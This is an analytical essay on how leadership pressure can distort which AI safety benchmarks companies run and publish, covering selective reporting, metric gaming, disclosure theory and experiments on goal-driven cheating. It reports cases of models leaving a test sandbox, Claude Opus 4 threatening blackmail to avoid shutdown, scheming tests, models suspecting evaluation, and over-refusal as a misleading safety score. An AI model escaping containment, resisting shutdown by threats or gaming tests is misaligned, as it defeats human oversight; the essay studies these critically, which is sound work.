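# How pressure from leaders affects the choice of AI safety benchmarks and the progress they report

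## What is chosen when a safety result is reported

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, and publish some of the results when they release a model. Outsiders use those results to judge whether the models are getting safer. The companies' leaders also have a stake in the results, which can help clear a model for release or delay its launch. Leadership pressure is an order, incentive or known preference from those in charge that favours one result over another. It can shape a safety result without anyone falsifying a number, because people inside the company decide what to test, how to run the test and which scores to publish. Direct evidence of such pressure in AI companies is scarce. Researchers know more about its effects in government bodies and other industries, where inquiries have made internal documents public.

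### Benchmarks, safety evaluations and system cards

A safety evaluation usually means any test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. A model may be able to break into a computer but decline to do it, and a developer that finds a strong hacking ability may still release the model with safeguards that block such requests from the general public. *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term only for tests of what a model tends to do.

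A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Safety benchmarks are one kind of safety evaluation; another is open-ended attempts by specialists to make a model misbehave. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when staff find a way that a model fails, they often turn it into a fixed set of tasks with defined criteria and track the scores across later models. A collection of benchmarks built this way mostly covers failures the company already knows about. OpenAI treats the scores as proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet.

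A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses the model's capabilities, safeguards, honesty, effect on users' wellbeing and conduct when it acts on its own. Some of the safeguard tests were new and harder than the old ones, so some scores may have no counterpart in an earlier card.

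### One claim, five choices

Anthropic wrote in a post of 13 November 2026 that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built" ("evals" is short for evaluations). It added that such a claim is only as sound as the test behind it. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), the company had already described many test suites as limited indicators of capability or safety. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any such result what the testers measured and which claims that supports, two questions borrowed from laboratory science.

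Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same month. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the model should not leave. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, so on this test the new model is much safer than the last. These figures come with no evidence of pressure from leaders, and the example is useful only because so many of the choices are visible.

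A safety result depends first on which property someone chose to measure. Leaving a sandbox is one of many kinds of unsafe conduct, and testing for another kind could give a different verdict. Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2, the broadly available version of the same model, than with Fable 5.1, and said that the safeguards were as robust as before. Fable 5.2 is worse on a measure that equates blocking with safety, but it may have improved on one that also penalises a developer for turning away harmless requests. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that its makers claim it measures. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a news report on the November post, relays the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a refusal test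 but fail to direct a person in crisis to human help.

The design of the test is also a choice. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. This gave them a reason to escape far more often than ordinary work would, so the 3.1% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 breaks out in daily use. Test designers can also push towards an alarming result, which their organisation may welcome. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one after another. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing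 body, complained that many such tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers in the area interpreted "cherry-picked results". Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, answered that a deliberately shocking demonstration was the best way to teach people what the risks look like.

Testers also choose the settings. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that scores can shift with the choice between multiple-choice and open questions, and with the order of the answer options. A model may respond well to the first message and badly to the fifth, so a test of single messages can miss failures that appear in longer conversations. Some models can also reason in writing before they answer, and the tester decides whether to switch this on. When OpenAI ran its own tests on Anthropic's models in 2025, Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without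 it on tests of scheming, which means covertly working against the wishes of the people in charge of the model. If a developer tested a model in one mode and sold it in the other, the published score would accurately describe a version that few people use.

The model version matters for the same reason. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so "the new model" could refer to either of them or to the underlying model without safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. For a test of dangerous ability, this mismatch errs on the side of caution, but a weaker early version would have made the test understate the released model's abilities.

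Last, someone decides which scores to publish and what to compare them with. Sandbox escapes fell by 18 percentage points compared with Mythos 5.1, but by only 0.2 points compared with Claude Opus 5.5, which had a rate of 3.3%. That smaller gap is about four scenarios in 1,800. If each scenario is an independent trial, two equally safe models would show a gap at least that large by chance about 70% of the time. A company could therefore report a large improvement or no change from the same experiment, depending on which model it named as the predecessor. Help Net Security gives all the figures, along with Anthropic's own caveat that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, which makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict.

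It is unclear how much that caveat matters. In an OpenAI study, models that often reason about what a tester wants were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when tested. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. This is one company's study, but it suggests that a test can rank models usefully even when it misestimates how often they misbehave.

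None of the five choices has a single correct answer. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that what to evaluate, how to do it and how to analyse the results are "rarely straightforward" questions. Developers could at least explain why they think their scores show safety, but *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says they usually do not.

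### Four practices that critics run together

Words such as "gaming" and "cherry-picking" get applied to several practices that differ in what is wrong with the published number.

*Selective reporting* means publishing some of the results obtained and withholding others because of what they show. For example, a developer might run eight tests of resistance to misuse and publish true scores for only the five on which its new model improved. Best-of-N selection is a special case in which a developer runs N versions or tests and reports only the highest score. This inflates the result even if all N versions are equally good.

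*Metric substitution* means replacing a measure of what matters with one that makes the results look better. Suppose a developer used to report how often its model gave usable help with building a weapon, and now reports how often the model's answer included a warning. The new figure is also accurate, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives usable help. Safetywashing, which means presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety, often takes this form.

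*Gaming the measured quantity* means raising the score without improving the property it is supposed to measure. For example, a team might train its model on a benchmark's published questions until the model refuses all of them, even though it still answers the same requests when they are reworded. The team has reported all its results and used the agreed measure.

*Falsification* makes the number untrue. A tester counts nine harmful answers in a hundred and writes down three.

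Outsiders need different evidence to detect each practice. A full list of the tests the developer ran would expose selective reporting, and its earlier reports on the same property would expose a substitution. Outsiders can detect gaming by testing the model on new questions, and falsification by checking the raw outputs. A company can use any of these practices except falsification and still truthfully say that every figure in its system card is correct.

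### Order, incentive and anticipation

Pressure from leaders can affect these decisions through orders, incentives and anticipation. An order is an explicit instruction, as when a chief executive tells the testing team to leave out a result. An incentive ties a reward or penalty to the outcome, such as a bonus that depends on launching by a certain date. Anticipation can happen without either, when staff know or guess which result their leaders would like and choose a test, setting or wording to suit, sometimes without noticing.

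An order, an incentive and a guess about what the boss wants can all lead to the same published table. A message may record the order and a contract may record the incentive, but the guess leaves no document, and the analyst who acted on it can usually give a technical reason for the choice, which may even be a good one. Outsiders also cannot read most of the relevant records. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing remains inside the companies that develop the models. External evaluators see more than the public does, though NPR described their relations with the companies as a "lopsided power dynamic" with potential conflicts of interest.

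Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its assessments. This access may reveal unpublished scores, but motives are harder to find. The public record will more often contain evidence that a developer selected its results than evidence of who wanted the selection.

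### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A measure can become less reliable once people in charge begin to steer by it. Writing about UK monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is stronger than Goodhart's because it leaves out "tend to". Goodhart's point is about correlation, and it can apply to safety benchmarks. Refusal rates may track safety well across models that nobody has trained to refuse, but track it badly once every developer trains for the refusal rate, even if everyone involved is honest.

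The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was the school achievement test, which he thought a valuable indicator under normal teaching. When scores become the goal of teaching, the test loses its value as an indicator and the teaching gets worse. Campbell adds to Goodhart that the pressure on those who produce the figure grows with its importance, and that the damage spreads from the figure to the activity it measures. The model that refuses to talk to anyone in crisis is an example of damage to the activity itself, since it has a flattering score but has become a worse model.

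AI safety tests meet Campbell's condition, since they now inform decisions about whether a company may release a model. The two adages give a reason to look for distortion, but they cannot show whether a given score is distorted or by how much.

### Honest reasons to change or withhold a measure

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Reporting a saturated benchmark tells readers very little, but its replacement can be weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become saturated by early 2026, and that the company based its judgement of Claude Opus 4.6 in this area primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic had a sound reason for the change, but the survey relies on the opinions of people whose employer has an interest in the answer. This leaves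 more room than an automatic score does for them to anticipate what their employer wants.

Other tests turn out to be flawed. Developers sometimes correct such errors publicly, even when the correction makes their results look worse. In February 2026 Anthropic lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 on one difficult examination from 53.1% to 53.0%, because a better method of detecting cheating had found three more instances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes a correction to wrong figures for a set of impossible coding tasks, made four weeks after the company had published the right ones in another document. A test can also become outdated without containing any error. OpenAI notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

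Secrecy also has a legitimate use, because a detailed report on how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding safety information: it might be useful to malicious actors, and it might be commercially sensitive. Only the first is a safety reason, and readers cannot tell which one explains an omission from a report. Running a test can also be dangerous. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

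Lack of time is the most ambiguous of these reasons. A tester with a week left before a launch has to drop some tests and may choose them fairly, but leaders usually set the launch date, so the omission can still be an effect of their pressure. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints "it is easy to do motivated reasoning" and to conclude that staying in the race requires cutting the tests a little short.

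A changed or missing benchmark is not by itself evidence of bad faith. It is more suspicious if the developer found the reason for the change only after seeing the score, if nobody ran both the old and new tests on the same model, or if the missing tests are mostly those on which the model did badly.

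## What formal models predict about selected scores

Statisticians can calculate how much selective reporting overstates a model's safety. Economists have worked out when a developer gains by withholding a result, when readers will infer that it has done so, and how people redirect their work once they know which scores count. Most of this theory treats the developer as a single decision-maker, so it cannot distinguish staff following a leader's order from staff anticipating what the leader wants.

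### The best of many noisy results

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model, all equally safe. Each score is the true value plus noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test and from randomness in the model's answers. If the noise is independent across versions and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then on average:

best score = true value + c(N) × σ

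Here c(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions, and going from ten to twenty adds only a third of a standard deviation.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer that chooses among tests. Suppose it runs twelve independent safety tests on an old and a new model that are equally safe, and noise gives the score difference on each test a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected average of the twelve differences is zero, but the four best have expected values of 4.9, 3.3, 2.4 and 1.6 points. A developer that publishes only those four would therefore report an average gain of about 3 points. A reader who thought these were the only tests run would calculate a standard error of 1.5 points for that average. The gain would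 then be about two standard errors above zero, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Testing each result for significance does not solve the problem. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still gives a false improvement one time in twenty, and the chance of at least one false improvement in twelve independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the twelve results must be significant at about the 0.4% level. Readers can apply this correction only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

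Real safety tests are rarely independent. For example, several may use the same AI model to grade the answers, so a quirk of the grader moves all their scores together. If every pair of differences has correlation ρ, the gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), because noise that all the tests share doesn't change which ones look best. In the twelve-test example, a correlation of 0.5 cuts the apparent gain from 3.1 points to 2.2, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to 1.0. But correlation makes the average of all twelve differences less reliable, because shared errors do not cancel out. At a correlation of 0.5, its standard error rises from 0.9 points to 2.2.

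This inflation appears on public leaderboards even if nobody hides anything, since the top model is there partly through luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it by repeatedly sampling a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models on each sample, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on the full set. Their estimates of the top score's inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two leaders' score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high, and 7 of the 13 new records in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that. If the 13 models in the leading group had been equally good and statistically independent, the formula above would have given an inflation of about 3 points. The estimate is lower partly because models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

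None of the 14 benchmarks measures safety, and the normal distribution is a poor fit for some safety tests, many of which look for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand requests, a single run of a 500-request test has a 61% chance of finding no failures. A developer that ran the test three times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one perfect result to publish.

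Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, propose a way to remove the reward for extra attempts. They studied Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some companies privately tested many variants there and published the best. A developer that enters two copies of the same model gets two chances at a high score, because each copy receives its own votes. Under the proposed scheme, the developer must also rank its own entries. If the votes contradict that ranking, all the entries involved receive the lowest of their scores. The copy that the developer ranked first can therefore never score more than its own votes earned, so entering a second copy brings almost no benefit. A safety tester could similarly require the developer to name, before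 the test, the version it expects to do best.

### Why silence should be bad news

Readers could protect themselves by assuming the worst about whatever a report leaves out. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sceptical buyers who do this can force a seller to reveal everything.

In a simple model, developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer knows its own score and can either publish it truthfully or withhold it. If readers at first assume that a silent developer has the average score of 50, every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Only developers below 50 then remain silent, so readers lower their estimate to 25, and every developer above 25 gains by publishing. The estimate keeps halving until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. If it happened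 with AI safety scores, nobody would need a rule requiring developers to publish them.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of what buyers know about AI products, observes that unravelling is "frequently incomplete" in practice. For example, when nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier food tend to disclose, while makers of less healthy food often do not. This may be partly because people fail to infer that undisclosed information is bad, which laboratory experiments have tested, but unravelling can also fail when every reader reasons perfectly.

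One reason, which the accounting scholar Ronald Dye gave in 1985, is that readers may not know whether the seller has anything to disclose. If the spread of scores stays the same but only half of the developers ran the test, and readers cannot tell which half, a silent developer may have a bad score or no score. Readers average over both possibilities, so unravelling stops at about 41. Developers with lower scores stay silent, and readers rate every silent developer at about 41. If 90% of developers had run the test, the cut-off would fall to 24. Readers are right on average in both cases, but they overrate the developers that hide bad scores and underrate those that never ran the test.

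Dye's assumption fits AI safety better than Grossman's and Milgrom's, because outsiders seldom know how many tests a developer ran. If readers knew that the four published gains in the earlier example came from twelve tests, they could subtract about 3 points and conclude that nothing had changed. But readers who see only the four gains cannot tell whether the developer ran four tests or twelve.

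The theory also assumes that publishing a score does the developer no harm. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that AI companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and suggests this is because capability scores help sell a product, whereas a report on its risks could make lawsuits more likely. If publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points would, then in the example every developer scoring below 20 stays silent, even when readers know that all the developers ran the test. A missing score is still a bad sign, but it does not necessarily mean that the developer got the lowest possible score.

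In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators work within a company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers one arrangement that would let the developer block the evaluators' findings but require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. The public would then know that the developer had findings to withhold, even without seeing them, which would remove the uncertainty that Dye's argument depends on.

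When a developer leaves out a public benchmark, outsiders can check part of this theory by running the benchmark on the new model and comparing the result with the scores the developer published. If developers withhold results because they are bad, the missing scores should be worse than the published ones. If they drop benchmarks because of saturation, the missing scores should be close to the maximum. Outsiders cannot run this check on private tests, which include many of the tests of whether a model can help with weapons.

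### Effort goes where the score is

So far the AI models have stayed the same and only the reporting has varied. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how measurement can also change the work. In their theory, an employer wants an employee to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, strongly rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better with a weak reward or a fixed salary.

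Unlike most of the theories here, this one separates the person in charge from the person doing the work, so it can describe pressure inside a company. Suppose leaders reward a safety team for the model's score on single dangerous requests, and nobody measures how the model behaves late in a long conversation. The team will spend its time on the single requests. The score will rise without the team hiding anything, but the model may be no safer in long conversations than before. This prediction depends on the two tasks competing for time. If the same training improves both, rewarding one also helps the other.

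Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the theory to the weights that a benchmark gives to its questions. A benchmark designer announces the weights, and a developer responds by spending money where it raises the total most. For a single question, the weight that serves society best is

v = w × x / (x + rs)

where w is the social value of improvement on that question, x is how readily effort raises the score, s is the variance of the noise and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If rs equals x, the question should carry only half the weight that its social value would suggest. Most benchmarks use a plain average instead. In a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, Haupt and colleagues found that training on example answers was the cheapest way to improve on half the questions, and that a plain average would steer developers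 towards those. A plain average of safety tests might likewise favour failures that a developer can fix with a batch of sample refusals.

Two of Haupt and colleagues' assumptions do not carry over well to AI safety. The designer in their theory wants the best outcome for society, whereas an AI company's leaders choose many of its safety measures themselves and also want to launch the product. Haupt and colleagues also based social value on what workers want from AI, which leaves out the harm that an unsafe model does to other people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes safety in a simulated market, where the benchmarks come to give it less weight than customers need. But this mismatch is built into the simulation, so it cannot show that real benchmarks neglect safety.

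Competition can add to the distortion. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) describe a game in which each developer's model has a hidden true quality, developers can pay for training that raises their benchmark scores, and rewards depend on rank. They prove that with current benchmarks this game generally has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one would gain by spending a little more to overtake a rival or by cutting its spending. They propose giving every model the same extra training on the benchmark's task before the test, so that further training by the developer gains it very little. In a case study with 3,000 steps of this training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

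Extra training before the test suits some safety tests better than others. The training makes it harder for a developer to hide a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. But in a test of whether a model tends to refuse, it would teach every model to refuse, and the tester would no longer be measuring the model that people use. Safety results also often feed into a decision about whether a model clears a pass mark. A developer that has cleared the mark gains nothing by overtaking a rival, so the race that Chen and colleagues describe may not arise.

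Combining many tests into one rating makes the rating harder to game, and how much harder depends on how the scores are combined. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring its model to the top of a leaderboard, assuming that training on one task leaves the others unchanged. On a suite of 24 tasks, the median model needed training on 13 if the leaderboard averaged the scores, and on 22 if it averaged each model's rate of wins against the others. But win rates depend on which rivals are included, and a developer that publishes its own table of safety results chooses the rivals.

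The evidence on whether developers behave as these theories predict is mixed, and it concerns capabilities rather than safety. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) followed 12 developers' ratings in eight categories on Arena. Trailing the leader by 10 more points was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the developer's next major release. This is consistent with developers working on the weaknesses that public comparisons reveal, but also with developers fixing weaknesses because customers complain. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the improvement.

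*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for inflation more directly by comparing estimates of the same models' ability from benchmarks that AI companies had probably optimised for and from benchmarks they had not. Estimates from the first group were only 0.12 units higher, which was not statistically significant evidence of optimising or strategic reporting. This is evidence against large, general inflation of capability scores, although an average over many companies could hide heavy inflation by a few. Researchers could repeat the comparison with safety benchmarks if enough models had scores on both kinds.

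An organisation can also produce a weak safety benchmark when its leaders do not care how the result comes out. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that private producers spend too little on expert questions and checks because whoever pays to make a benchmark valid shares the benefit with everyone who relies on the scores.

### Choosing a test for its effect on the audience

A developer can report every result and still influence the verdict by its choice of test. In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion (2011), a sender decides what kind of evidence to produce. The receiver knows how the sender produced it and draws the correct conclusion. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) illustrates the theory with an academic adviser who wants a company to hire his student. One student in three is excellent and the rest are weak.

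Suppose the company hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be excellent. With no information it hires nobody, and with full information it hires only the third of students who are excellent. The adviser does better if he recommends all the excellent students and half of the weak ones. Half of those he recommends are then excellent, so the company hires all of them, or two-thirds of the students.

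The same model applies if a developer takes the adviser's place and a regulator takes the company's. A test that passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones gets twice as many models approved as an accurate test would. The regulator makes no mistake in approving them, but it gains nothing from the test, because by its own standard approving an even mix of safe and unsafe models is no better than approving none. If the regulator instead demands 90% confidence that a model is safe, the developer's best test can pass only one in eighteen unsafe models, and the share of all models approved falls from 67% to 37%.

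The receiver's knowledge also limits what the sender can do. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) explains that the receiver's beliefs after the test, averaged over all its possible results, must equal the receiver's beliefs before it. A pass on a lenient test is therefore less convincing. This limit no longer holds when readers do not know how lenient the test is, which is common in safety reporting, and a developer can then do better than the theory allows.

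The theory also requires the sender to commit in advance to a test and to reporting its result. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) keeps this condition when it applies the theory to AI systems that advise people. AI developers can often change or omit a test after seeing its result, as in the situations described in the earlier sections. They could make the required commitment through preregistration, which means recording the tests, settings and pass marks before the results are known. This would stop them from picking four tests out of twelve after seeing the results, but they could still preregister a test that most unsafe models pass.

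It is hard to establish from decisions alone that someone has used this kind of persuasion. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) works out when a record of choices is consistent with it, but an analyst must know both what the decision-maker wanted and how its choices varied with the truth. For AI safety, the analyst would need to know which of the approved models were in fact unsafe. Researchers can examine the test more easily. In the theory, the sender's best test passes every safe model and some unsafe ones, so researchers could run a developer's test on models they have deliberately made unsafe and count how many pass. A high count would show that the test is lenient, but the leniency could come from carelessness as easily as from strategy.

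## Experiments and surveys on measurement under pressure

In a laboratory experiment, researchers can compare what people report with the true result, so they can show that a particular pressure causes misreporting. Surveys of professionals indicate how often people face such pressure at work, but researchers usually cannot check the answers. The participants in the studies below were mostly students, politicians and medical statisticians, and none of the studies sampled people who test AI models.

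### False claims about a missed target

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds to make as many words as they could from seven letters, which changed each round. The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words.

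The researchers told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, the 90th percentile in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could take $2 from an envelope for each successful round. The students handed in their words and their claims separately and anonymously, so they had reason to think that nobody could compare the two. But a final round used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match the papers.

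| | Do your best | Goal | Goal with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Students who made at least one false claim of success | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Rounds with nine or more valid words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

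The unpaid goal roughly doubled the share of students who made a false claim, and the paid goal roughly tripled it. Both estimates are imprecise because the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5 to 34 percentage points for the effect of the paid goal and about −3 to 27 for the unpaid goal. Schweitzer and colleagues found the unpaid goal's effect significant because they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The evidence is stronger for the two goal groups combined, whose rate of false claims was significantly higher even in a two-sided test. Among students with a goal, pay made no significant difference.

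A manager who saw only the ticked boxes would have thought the paid goal raised the success rate by 20 points, from 13.5% to 33.3%. The true rise was 12 points, so more than a third of the apparent progress was false. Even the true rise may be partly due to chance, since the groups did not differ significantly in the number of valid words they made.

False claims were most common when students had just missed the goal of nine words. In the paid group, students with eight valid words claimed success almost half the time. Schweitzer and colleagues think that most false claims were deliberate, because the students had plenty of time to count and those with goals seldom made the opposite mistake. Some students may have accepted a doubtful word because it was their ninth, and the experiment cannot fully separate this from lying. Accepting a doubtful word is closer to what an AI tester does when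 deciding whether an ambiguous answer counts as harmful. If a model needs one fewer harmful answer to pass, the tester has a reason to count an ambiguous one as harmless.

The students were not motivated only by money. Only one took a dollar for a round that he or she admitted missing, although anyone in the paid group could have emptied the envelope. Most students with goals made no false claims. Schweitzer and colleagues caution that goals may not increase dishonesty much where other people can see the work and hold its author accountable.

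Later experiments suggest that cheating depends on how rewards are tied to performance. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon used another word game to compare a bonus for reaching a target with a fixed rate per word and with a tournament. Participants cheated most under the target scheme, even though they were about equally productive under all three. A fixed rate pays the same for every word, whereas the word that reaches a target earns the whole bonus. Safety tests that determine whether a company may release a model often work like the target scheme.

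AI developers also face a new target with each model. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, a follow-up laboratory study, found that a series of high goals increased unethical behaviour, and suggested that pursuing one hard goal after another wears down self-control. That explanation is doubtful, because Martin Hagger and colleagues found almost no such loss of self-control when 23 laboratories ran a standard test for it in 2016. Consecutive high goals could still increase unethical behaviour for some other reason.

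Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose research had established that specific, difficult goals improve performance, objected to this criticism. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and two colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that goals are like a strong medication, with real benefits and systematic side effects. The type of goal may matter more than whether to set one. In laboratory and field studies, Welsh, Bush and colleagues found that people with learning goals behaved less unethically than people with outcome goals and performed no worse (*Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, 2019). A learning goal is to work out how to do a task well. For a safety team, that might mean finding out why a model gives harmful answers, while an outcome goal would be to get the rate of harmful answers below 2%.

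### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The students knew that a tick was not a word, but people in a company can lose sight of the difference between a measure and what it stands for. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers might track its score on a customer survey. A manager who treats the score as the goal will choose a project that raises it over one that would please customers more.

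*Lost in translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) found in two experiments that managers tended to treat a measure as if it were the strategy behind it, and that this tendency was weaker when their pay depended on several measures of the same aim. This is probably because seeing imperfect measures disagree reminds people that none of them is the real goal.

Unlike the cheating in the word game, surrogation can be sincere. A safety team that has come to equate refusals with safety will honestly report that a model with more refusals is safer. An investigator would find no order from above and no staff who knew they were misleading people. Leaders may still have caused the problem by asking about one number at every meeting.

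Tracking several measures gives the developer more results to choose from when it decides what to publish, a drawback that the experiments on pay do not address. This remedy for surrogation therefore works best if the developer publishes all the measures.

Leaders can also change their minds about which goal matters after seeing the figures. Julian Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Elected Officials Evaluate Performance?*, studied this in survey experiments with Danish politicians, some of whom favoured public providers of services and others private ones. When the figures conflicted with their preference, the politicians tended to shift their priorities towards goals that supported it, which they could do without disputing the figures.

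If a new model improves only on resistance to misuse, an AI company's leaders might similarly respond by deciding that this matters more than honesty. The politicians had ideological commitments, and their survey answers had no consequences for them, so the effect may be larger or smaller at an AI company. But leaders who want to launch a product also have a preference, and ranking the goals is part of their job. A tester who follows the new ranking may not see it as pressure.

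### Readers who trust silence

The disclosure theory in the previous section predicts that sceptical readers can force developers to reveal poor results. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this idea with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player, the sender, learned a number and could show it to the other player, the receiver, or keep quiet, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

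Senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. The senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more. With these receivers, withholding a bad number was often the profitable choice.

Every receiver knew that the sender had seen a number, so this failure cannot come from doubt about whether the sender had anything to disclose. A rule that made AI companies list every test they had run, without the scores, would put readers in the same position as these receivers. It would help readers who think carefully about what is missing, but many receivers in this game still guessed too high, so other readers may overestimate the missing scores.

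The receivers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback on what senders had withheld. Most readers of system cards are in that situation, since they seldom learn what a missing test would have shown. Regulators and professional evaluators may do better because they see many reports and sometimes run the missing tests themselves. The game also had no one who could warn the receiver. In AI, a rival company or a journalist can point out an omission, and a single sceptical expert can inform thousands of readers.

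### What statisticians report about requests and pressure

Medical statisticians, like AI testers, produce numbers that other people hope will come out a certain way. *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting* (2018), by Min Qi Wang, Alice Yan and Ralph Katz, surveyed 390 American biostatisticians who advise other researchers. For each of 18 kinds of inappropriate request, the statisticians reported how often they had received it in the past five years and how serious they thought it was.

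Berezow (2018), in *1 in 4 Statisticians Say They Were Asked to Commit Scientific Fraud*, reports that only 3% of the statisticians surveyed had been asked to falsify statistical significance, and 7% to change data to get a desired outcome. By comparison, 24% had been asked to remove or alter records to support a hypothesis, and 55% to under-report results that were not significant. Requests for selective reporting were far more common than requests for outright falsification.

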